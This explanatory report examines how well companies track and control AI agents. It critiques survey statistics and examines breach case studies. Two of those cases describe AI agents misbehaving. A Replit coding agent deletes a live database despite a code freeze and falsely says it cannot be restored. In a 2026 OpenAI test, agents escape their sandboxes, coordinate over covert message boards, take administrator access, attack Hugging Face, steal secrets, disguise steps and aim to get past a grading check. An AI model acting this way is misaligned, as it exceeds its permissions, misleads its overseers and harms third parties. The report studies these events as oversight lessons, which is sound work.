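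The 47 per cent is also doubtful. CSO Online gives the mean share of agents not actively monitored and secured as 53 per cent. The blogger t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, in *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, cites Gravitee's full report as saying that 47.1 per cent are monitored or secured. Whoever wrote the press release seems to have swapped the two shares, though Gravitee may have another explanation. Using 53 per cent would raise the estimate to almost 1.7 million.

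Multiplying by either percentage may give the wrong total, because a mean across firms can differ greatly from the share of all agents that are unmonitored. Suppose one firm has 10 agents and doesn't monitor 9 of them, while another has 190 and doesn't monitor 19. The firms' unmonitored shares are 90 and 10 per cent, which average 50 per cent, but only 28 of the 200 agents, or 14 per cent, are unmonitored. Gravitee's method overstates the total if firms with many agents monitor a larger share of them than other firms do, and understates it if they monitor a smaller share.

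Even a correct count would depend on what "actively monitored" means. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of organisations in the Token Security survey monitored their agents only periodically. Respondents might disagree about whether a weekly review, for example, counts as active monitoring.

Gravitee published still more exact numbers from its June survey: 7,239,650 agents, of which 2,445,553 were fully autonomous. Mitchell attributes the total to the respondents, but that would mean about 9,650 agents for each of the 750 respondents, so Gravitee probably extrapolated again. Such an estimate can't be accurate to the nearest agent. Gravitee defines "fully autonomous" as able to decide and act without approval. An agent like that may still have complete logs and a working off switch, so the 2.4 million aren't necessarily unsupervised.

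### Scanning the internet for open servers

Researchers can count some things without surveying anyone. For example, a server that offers tools to agents through MCP will answer an opening message from any program that can reach it, and the reply shows whether the server requires a login.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 live MCP servers, or about 41 per cent, let anyone use their tools without authentication. The researchers found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each one the protocol's opening message to confirm which were live MCP servers. When two researchers checked a random sample of 100, only one was not a real MCP server.

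Zhou and colleagues examined some of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The study shows that serious exposure happens, but the 41 per cent is not the share of servers leaking company data.

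*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gives a much higher figure from July, when 91.8 per cent of the 414 servers tested lacked OAuth. Some of those required an API key or a fixed token instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. Counted the same way, about 70 per cent of the servers in the earlier study lacked OAuth. Padilla also left out servers that rejected every test message, which are presumably better protected than average.

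Within three days, 41.6 per cent of the servers Padilla confirmed in one scan had disappeared. Many were probably short-lived tests, so a single day's count is a poor guide to how many servers stay open for months.

The counts also depend heavily on what the scanner looks for. OpenClaw, a popular agent usually run on people's own computers, is an example. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found over 900 OpenClaw gateways without authentication. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* cites a scan by the security firm Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 instances exposed online, and *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks in late March that found about 500,000 facing the internet. The first count covers only gateways without a login, while the other two cover instances that outsiders can reach. Use of OpenClaw was also growing quickly. Of the roughly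 500,000 instances in the largest count, observers found material security risks in just over 30,000.

None of these scans would find the wholesaler's invoice agent, because it sends requests to the mail service and the accounts system but doesn't answer requests from outside. Scans also miss servers on private company networks and those running on an employee's own machine, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. An outsider also can't tell whether the owner of an exposed server has forgotten it or is watching it closely. Scans measure carelessness about access, which only partly overlaps with losing track of agents.

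Security vendors can observe the systems of companies that install their products. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) uses data from more than 1,200 organisations that use the cloud security company Orca. Such data doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, but it covers only the cloud systems that customers have connected to Orca.

### Searching public code for keys

Researchers also search public code for credentials that developers have published by mistake. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that found 28.65 million newly leaked credentials in 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand of these (24,008) were in MCP configuration files, which store the settings that connect agents to tools. Fewer than one in ten of the credentials in those files (2,117) were valid, meaning that they gave access to something.

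Other leaked keys may also belong to agents, since agents can use the same keys as any other software, but a search can't show which ones do. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats GitGuardian's similar count for 2024 as a vendor's measurement and concludes from it only that people who build agents work in an environment where many credentials have already leaked.

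Academic work supports that conclusion. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services on public web pages, including some that belonged to a bank that regulators treat as important to the world financial system. But developers were leaving keys in code long before agents existed, so this is evidence of poor credential handling in general.

*Scanning the Harness* (2026), a more specific audit of how developers configure coding agents, found security exposures in 409 public set-ups, or 15.4 per cent of those it examined. The most common was a connection to a tool server that didn't specify which version to run, so a later and possibly harmful version could replace the one the developer had checked. These exposures are risky settings, and most may never lead to an incident. Companies also keep much of their code private, and the set-ups there could be better or worse.

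### Incomplete inventories and the missing rate of harm

The best-supported claim is that many companies lack a complete list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey for the identity vendor Strata, with 285 responses from autumn 2025. It found that 21 per cent kept a real-time registry, 32 per cent had records that were less current, 8 per cent had none and 9 per cent were unsure. Most of the rest planned to build one within a year. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Strata helped write the questions. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* also found that 21 per cent had a full and current inventory. In the EMA survey, 47 per cent lacked "an automated, centralized inventory of all agents", in TechInformed's wording.

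These figures imply that between about half and four-fifths of the organisations surveyed lack a good inventory, depending on how strict the test is. The sponsors all have an interest in finding gaps, but admitting to an incomplete inventory makes respondents look less competent, so they have little reason to exaggerate. The questions also cover something a security manager should know. Similar reasoning supports the claim that many companies can't fully trace what their agents did, which the Strata, EMA and Palo Alto surveys all found using different questions. The exact percentages deserve little weight, and smaller companies with only one or two agents may be quite different.

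No survey gives a usable rate of harm. Such a rate needs a count of harmful events and a count of agents, but the surveys mostly report the share of organisations with at least one event. That share depends on how many agents each organisation has. If every agent had the same independent yearly chance p of causing an incident, an organisation with n agents would have at least one incident with probability:

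1 − (1 − p)^n

An organisation with 10 agents has a 65 per cent chance of at least one incident if each agent has about a 10 per cent chance of causing one. With 500 agents, the same overall chance requires only about 0.2 per cent per agent. The same survey result could therefore come from agents whose chances of causing an incident differ fiftyfold, even if everyone agreed on what counts as an incident.

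## What harm has followed at ordinary companies?

Individual cases show how harm happens, how long companies take to notice it and what limits the damage, although surveys can't show how often agents do harm. Two of the best-documented cases involve no AI agent. In both, a company left something in place that it no longer needed, much as the wholesaler did with its invoice agent's key.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

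Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated and detailed the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

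The router, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the small orders once they had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without limit if anything started it, which didn't happen for another seven years.

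In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The developers meant the code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. The setting still started Power Peg on that server.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30, each referring to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to work out what had gone wrong.

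Power Peg responded to 212 customer orders that morning by sending millions of orders to the exchanges, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors paid or received the wrong price too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

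Senior staff saw the problem almost at once, because a large position was building up in an account Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limits nor raised an alarm. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible. Engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

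Of the five abilities, Knight clearly lacked three. It didn't know that Power Peg was live, couldn't stop SMARS in time and had no way to undo the trades without a heavy loss. Staff could presumably have disconnected the router from the market much earlier, but the SEC faulted Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to do that. That lack of guidance is more a gap in institutional control, as Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term, than a missing off switch.

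Knight's compliance department had compiled a list of the firm's controls the year before and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it never considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. Knight corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 accident.

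The Power Peg case shows that unused software can become dangerous when other people change the systems around it. It can't show how a language model behaves when nobody is watching, because Power Peg followed fixed rules. A change elsewhere could also make the wholesaler's invoice agent dangerous. For example, the supplier of the accounts system might change the "ready for payment" mark so that it releases the money immediately instead of waiting for the weekly payment run. The agent would behave exactly as before, but nobody could catch its mistakes before the money left.

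### An old test account at Microsoft

In the second case, attackers guessed the password to a Microsoft test account in late November 2023, then read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft (2024) disclosed the breach the following January. The American and British governments attribute the group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

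According to Microsoft, the attackers reached the executives' mail through a test account. They got into the account by trying a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. The test account had no second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. They used it to take over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They then created their own applications and used the old one to give the new ones permission to open mailboxes.

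The test application got its access through OAuth, as the invoice agent does. Changing the test account's password wouldn't have locked the attackers out of the mailboxes, because by then they controlled applications that had their own permissions.

Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, and reconstructed it from logs of programs reading mail. It removed the attackers' access to the mailboxes on or about the next day, according to a company stock market filing.

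In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the attackers had reached its source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails also contained passwords or keys that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company had to warn those customers as it found them.

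Microsoft calls both the test account and the application "legacy" but doesn't say whether anyone was still responsible for them. People often describe the account as forgotten, which is a reasonable guess. Microsoft says its current rules would have required the second login check on a new account of this kind, so nobody had brought the old one up to standard or withdrawn the application's access. Afterwards Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems even where this disrupted existing business processes. Fear of disruption was probably one reason it had left such systems alone, as it is for the wholesaler's administrator who can't tell what "inv-recon-2" does.

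### Salesloft Drift: one supplier's tokens, hundreds of customers

In August 2025 attackers used credentials belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to enter the systems of companies that had installed it. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, which companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find likely buyers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Drift stored OAuth tokens that could open all those records.

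Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which found that the attackers accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, downloaded code and added a guest user. They later entered the cloud systems that ran Drift and took the customers' tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce from about 8 to 18 August. They searched this data for more passwords and keys. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft first believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected, but by 28 August Larsen and colleagues had found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read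 mail in a few Google accounts.

Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves, so Salesloft had to ask them to cancel those keys.

The attackers bypassed Drift's chat agent and used its tokens directly. Neither Salesloft nor Larsen and colleagues trace the theft to anything Drift's language model did. A survey of "incidents involving an AI agent" might well count this breach, but the same thing could have happened to any product that stored so many customers' tokens.

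Attackers targeted more than 700 Drift customers, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. They used much the same method on all of them, so differences in the outcome are some evidence of how each company managed its integrations.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, was using Drift and knew it was connected (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August and explored how it stored its data, on and off, for more than four days. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export. Cloudflare heard about this from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, 11 days after the first login. Its investigators could reconstruct nearly every step from the remaining logs,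 so Cloudflare had the information it needed to detect the intrusion but wasn't monitoring that information at the time. The stolen text contained 104 working credentials for Cloudflare's own services. The company replaced them and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security. Its chief information security officer, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the token was due to be retired at the end of August. Zscaler had chosen the delay, a sensible precaution, to make sure that nothing still used the connection. The attackers arrived during those weeks and took customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. About a week after the thefts ended, Zscaler received its first warning and immediately cancelled the token, which Curry admitted made little difference by then.

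A third security company, SpyCloud, appears to have had an orphaned connection. Its *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes it as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but a token still linked Drift to its Salesforce records. SpyCloud cut the connection when it learned of the theft, and it believes the attackers saw only standard customer information. Unlike Zscaler, it does not explain why the token was still active.

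*The Salesloft incident* (2025), by the identity software company Okta, reports that somebody tried one of the stolen tokens on Okta's Salesforce account. The token was valid, but the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from a fixed list of internet addresses. This worked without Okta needing to know about the theft. However, Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the restrictions take days or weeks to set up and need help from each supplier, and Okta adds that many services don't offer them.

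Okta has a commercial interest in telling this story, but Salesloft's advice to customers supports the technical point, because all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. In November, Okta reported in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that the controls it required of critical suppliers had also protected it when attackers compromised Gainsight, another software supplier.

Security questionnaires gave less protection. Curry said that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's, and probably hundreds of others. A customer could have known that Drift existed, named an owner for it and filed the paperwork without knowing how Salesloft stored the token.

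### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In the Drift case people used an agent's access, but in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit did the damage itself. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and writing about it on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

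Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. They were text in the agent's instructions, and no technical control enforced them. The agent's credentials still allowed it to alter and delete data, so the freeze would hold only if the model followed the warnings.

SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest problem. Developers normally work on a separate copy of the data, so that a mistake like this deletion is only a nuisance and can't affect customers. On Replit at the time, the agent could reach the live database during development, and SaaStr admits it had never occurred to the company that the development and live databases might be the same.

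Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute this. He called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier states and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application uses one database and the editor uses another.

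The agent's explanation deserves less weight than it received. When Lemkin questioned it, it produced an apology and a statement that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, a word that both Fortune and SaaStr repeat. This is a language model's text about its earlier output, and nobody has shown that it describes the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and recovered the data, and The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that expressly includes database changes.

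In terms of the five abilities, Lemkin knew about the agent, was responsible for using it and could find out what it had done. He had no reliable way to stop it, because all he could do was give it another instruction. He could undo the deletion, but he almost believed the agent when it said he couldn't. A less stubborn customer might have accepted that answer and lost the data for good.

The public record of the case is partly wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the data loss as permanent. Fortune and the blogger Vanlightly both report that Lemkin recovered the data. The OECD says the entry's summary is AI-generated and not an official view. Anyone who relied on the entry to count serious incidents would misclassify this one.

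Vanlightly also mentions that a few days later, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta. Gupta was experimenting with the tool on his own, so this wasn't a company losing control of an agent. But he too had started the agent and knew it was running.

### Known agents and forgotten access

The table treats three of Drift's customers separately, because the same theft exposed a different weakness at each.

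| Case | Known or forgotten | Ability missing | Time to discover and stop | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Forgotten code in a known system | Know, stop and undo | Staff saw the positions at the opening but not the cause; orders stopped after 45 minutes | Very little |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Old account and application, probably forgotten | Probably know or name an owner | Six or seven weeks to discover, about a day to remove | Mail logs that revealed the intrusion |
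| Cloudflare, through Drift, 2025 | Known and in use | See in time | 11 days to discover; Salesloft had cut access after 8 | Theft confined to support cases; 104 credentials replaced |
| Zscaler, through Drift, 2025 | Known, out of use and awaiting removal | Stop in time | Warned about a week after the thefts ended; token cancelled at once | Very little |
| SpyCloud, through Drift, 2025 | Former supplier's token, probably forgotten | Probably know | Cut off once SpyCloud learned of the theft | Only standard customer fields exposed, SpyCloud believes |
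| SaaStr, using Replit, 2025 | Known agent with too much access | Stop | Exact times unclear; Lemkin was using the agent himself | A rollback that the agent had said wouldn't work |

Three of the six cases involved something the company had probably forgotten: Power Peg, Microsoft's test application and SpyCloud's token. In the other three, the company knew what it had. SaaStr's was the only case in which an AI agent did the damage by its own actions. That agent was a tool its user was watching, not a shadow agent or an orphan, and it had access to data it should never have been able to delete. Gupta's case has the same pattern.

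The evidence that forgotten software does serious harm comes mostly from ordinary programs and integrations, while the agent failures here happened because known agents had too much access. One company and one hobbyist are far too few to show that this is typical of agent failures, but their cases do show that a complete inventory wouldn't prevent every failure. Even if SaaStr had listed the Replit agent in a register, with Lemkin as its named owner, the agent would still have deleted the database.

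Narrower access would have helped with both kinds. Lemkin needed an agent that couldn't reach live data. Microsoft's attackers would have gained much less from the forgotten test application if it could have opened only test systems. An inventory helps mainly with forgotten access, because a company has to find an old token before cancelling it.

The times in the table also suggest that stopping quickly helps less than one might expect. The attackers copied Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes, so a person alerted at the start of the export would probably have been too late. Both Cloudflare and Knight had a better chance to act earlier, on warnings that didn't look urgent. In the four days before the export, somebody using Drift's token was counting records and testing limits. At Knight, emails went unread for an hour and a half before the damage began.

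### Why published cases mislead

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they were. Knight moved share prices on a public exchange, and a regulator investigated. Microsoft told investors about the attack in a stock market filing. Drift's customers learned of the theft from their suppliers and had to warn their own customers, although CyberScoop found that only about 40 of the more than 700 targets had said anything publicly. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment to a large audience when the agent deleted his data.

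A company that loses a week's work to an agent and restores it from a backup has no comparable reason to publish. Cases with good timelines also tend to come from companies with good logs. Cloudflare could list the attackers' actions to the second, whereas a company with poor records might never produce a usable account. Published cases therefore probably overstate how severe the usual failure is and how well companies can reconstruct it.

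The bias matters most when comparing known agents with unknown ones. A case can appear as an agent failure only if someone connects the damage to an agent, which is much easier when a user is watching the agent work. If the wholesaler's invoice agent paid a supplier twice, the accounts department would probably record a clerical error and ask for the money back. Many companies don't even know whether anything happened. In a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by the security vendor HiddenLayer, cited by NHI Mgmt Group, 31 per cent didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year.

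## How did OpenAI miss what its own agents were doing in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times, starting in late May. There is much more public evidence about this case than about most, because OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August and outside researchers examined part of the record.

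### The test and its shared package store

Before OpenAI releases a model, it runs cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well the model can attack computer systems. In one of these, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI turns off some safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do without them. To contain the model, it relies instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have no route to the internet.

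The sandboxes shared one service. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and let agents fetch packages from it. Artifactory could reach the internet to download those packages. Many agents logged in with the same credential, which also let them upload files. OpenAI meant agents in separate runs to work alone, but they could all read and write files in the same place.

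An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, had a smaller part. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up, though, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198.

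| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a file | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
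| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt Artifactory; evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access, started a new board and broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 16–17 July | – | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | Responders followed up an alert, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

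### What one team saw in May

The first notes came from ordinary training tasks, not from hacking tests. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. Its failed attempt to reach the internet through Artifactory left a file there. (OpenAI's list of events dates the first such file to 20 April.) On 12 May another agent needed a missing file from a protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board.

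By 26 May agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to the technical report, "an internal team" observed an agent using the message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, what the team made of it or whom they told. Somebody at the company had therefore seen both things that made the attack possible, more than six weeks before it happened.

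The delay mattered more because OpenAI was still training the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents more likely to use Artifactory as a message board in the tests. If so, the model learned part of its later behaviour after a team had already seen an example of it.

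### The June alert

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before and created accounts there. OpenAI seems to have discovered this only on 5 July, so the on-call staff probably didn't know how much access the agents had. The staff could also explain an attack alert innocently, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack computers, and somebody has to check whether they are attacking the right target. Each time staff let such a run continue, the next alert can seem more normal, which accident researchers call normalisation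 of deviance.

This is only a guess at the staff's reasons, because OpenAI doesn't give them. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning.

### Repairing the server but not the behaviour

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that let agents run commands on the server. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with the known route to administrator access closed. They also stopped giving the shared credential to new runs and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

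This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a software flaw, but it didn't address the agents' cooperation, which had gone on without permission for weeks. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

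Other people at OpenAI knew about the board. One team had seen activity on it in late May, and the responders on 27 June had found it while tracing their alert. Eight days after that alert, the leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about it. If they had, they would have had reason to ask why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating and whether they would do so again. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet and set up a new board by a different method.

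OpenAI's two publications differ slightly on how much the company was at fault. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". Sabin (2026) is blunter in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writing that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article, which reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed.

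The Times saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the published opening describes a general worry about monitoring and does not mention the message board. If the account is right, people who could change the tests had heard the concern but put the schedule first, so better communication between teams would not have been enough.

### Two companies investigate the same break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the new board. Over the next three days agents used credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They also copied four private code repositories and took a limited amount of private data.

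Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI was a customer, and the next day it asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory held thousands of the agents' messages about the attack.

OpenAI found the connection through an alert about something else. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool itself.

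The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so each company had evidence that the other needed. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

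OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

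OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, though OpenAI found others that refused.

The agents also didn't need the attack to pass the test. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning referred to a check on how an agent had obtained its flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

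METR worked under tight limits. Three of its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the period the transcripts covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of them dated from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, about the models, their instructions, what they did and in what order, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work, but METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

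Those terms did not cover the notes that agents left during training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or its handling of the incident. METR therefore provides strong evidence about what the agents did over a few days in July, but almost none about why OpenAI's staff missed it. The public depends mainly on OpenAI and on former or anonymous employees to explain that. By October OpenAI had fired safety staff who took part in the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of them published a letter in response to allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

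METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught some of the agents' errors only after a while and expects that others remain. It noticed no case of the model misleading it, but couldn't rule this out.

The two reports seem to conflict on whether the agents' records are reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had disguised what a step did. All of these disguises were small and obvious trials. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the record METR received, but neither report explains this. The conflict matters because a company needs a record that an agent can't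 change in order to see what the agent does.

### Accounts, keys and models that nobody was counting

OpenAI knew that it was running ExploitGym and could presumably have named the people in charge of it, whereas the wholesaler didn't know its invoice agent existed. But OpenAI lacked a reliable count of several things that agents used, created or left behind.

Many runs shared an Artifactory credential, which made it harder to tell the agents apart. The credential also gave the agents a common place to write, and they used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw.

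On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Unlike ordinary forgotten accounts, such as Microsoft's old test account, these 22 had not been set up by anyone at the company, so checks made when an employee leaves or a project ends would not have found them. A company could find them only by comparing its existing accounts with the ones its staff meant to create.

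Agents also left keys and code in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the internal network could read without logging in. On 19 July, during a separate test, agents running on a different research model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. This was partly a consequence of the earlier failures, since OpenAI could hardly have cleaned up after an attack it hadn't yet noticed. It also shows that a run can still have effects after it ends if a later agent can use what it left behind.

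The last gap appeared during the clean-up. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from that family, still in use with little traffic. OpenAI doesn't link it to any harm, but the company missed it while looking for these models as hard as it ever would, with its executives following the work. Low traffic probably made the checkpoint harder to find.

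OpenAI also lacked a quick way to stop evaluations across the company. It is now developing a tool to find and halt them by type of agent or task, so responders in July presumably had nothing as complete. The attack on Hugging Face had slowed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects some outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was.

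### Would better monitoring have caught it?

According to OpenAI, the tests left out safeguards that it already used in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from those products cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by more than a hundredfold. The products also offer a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

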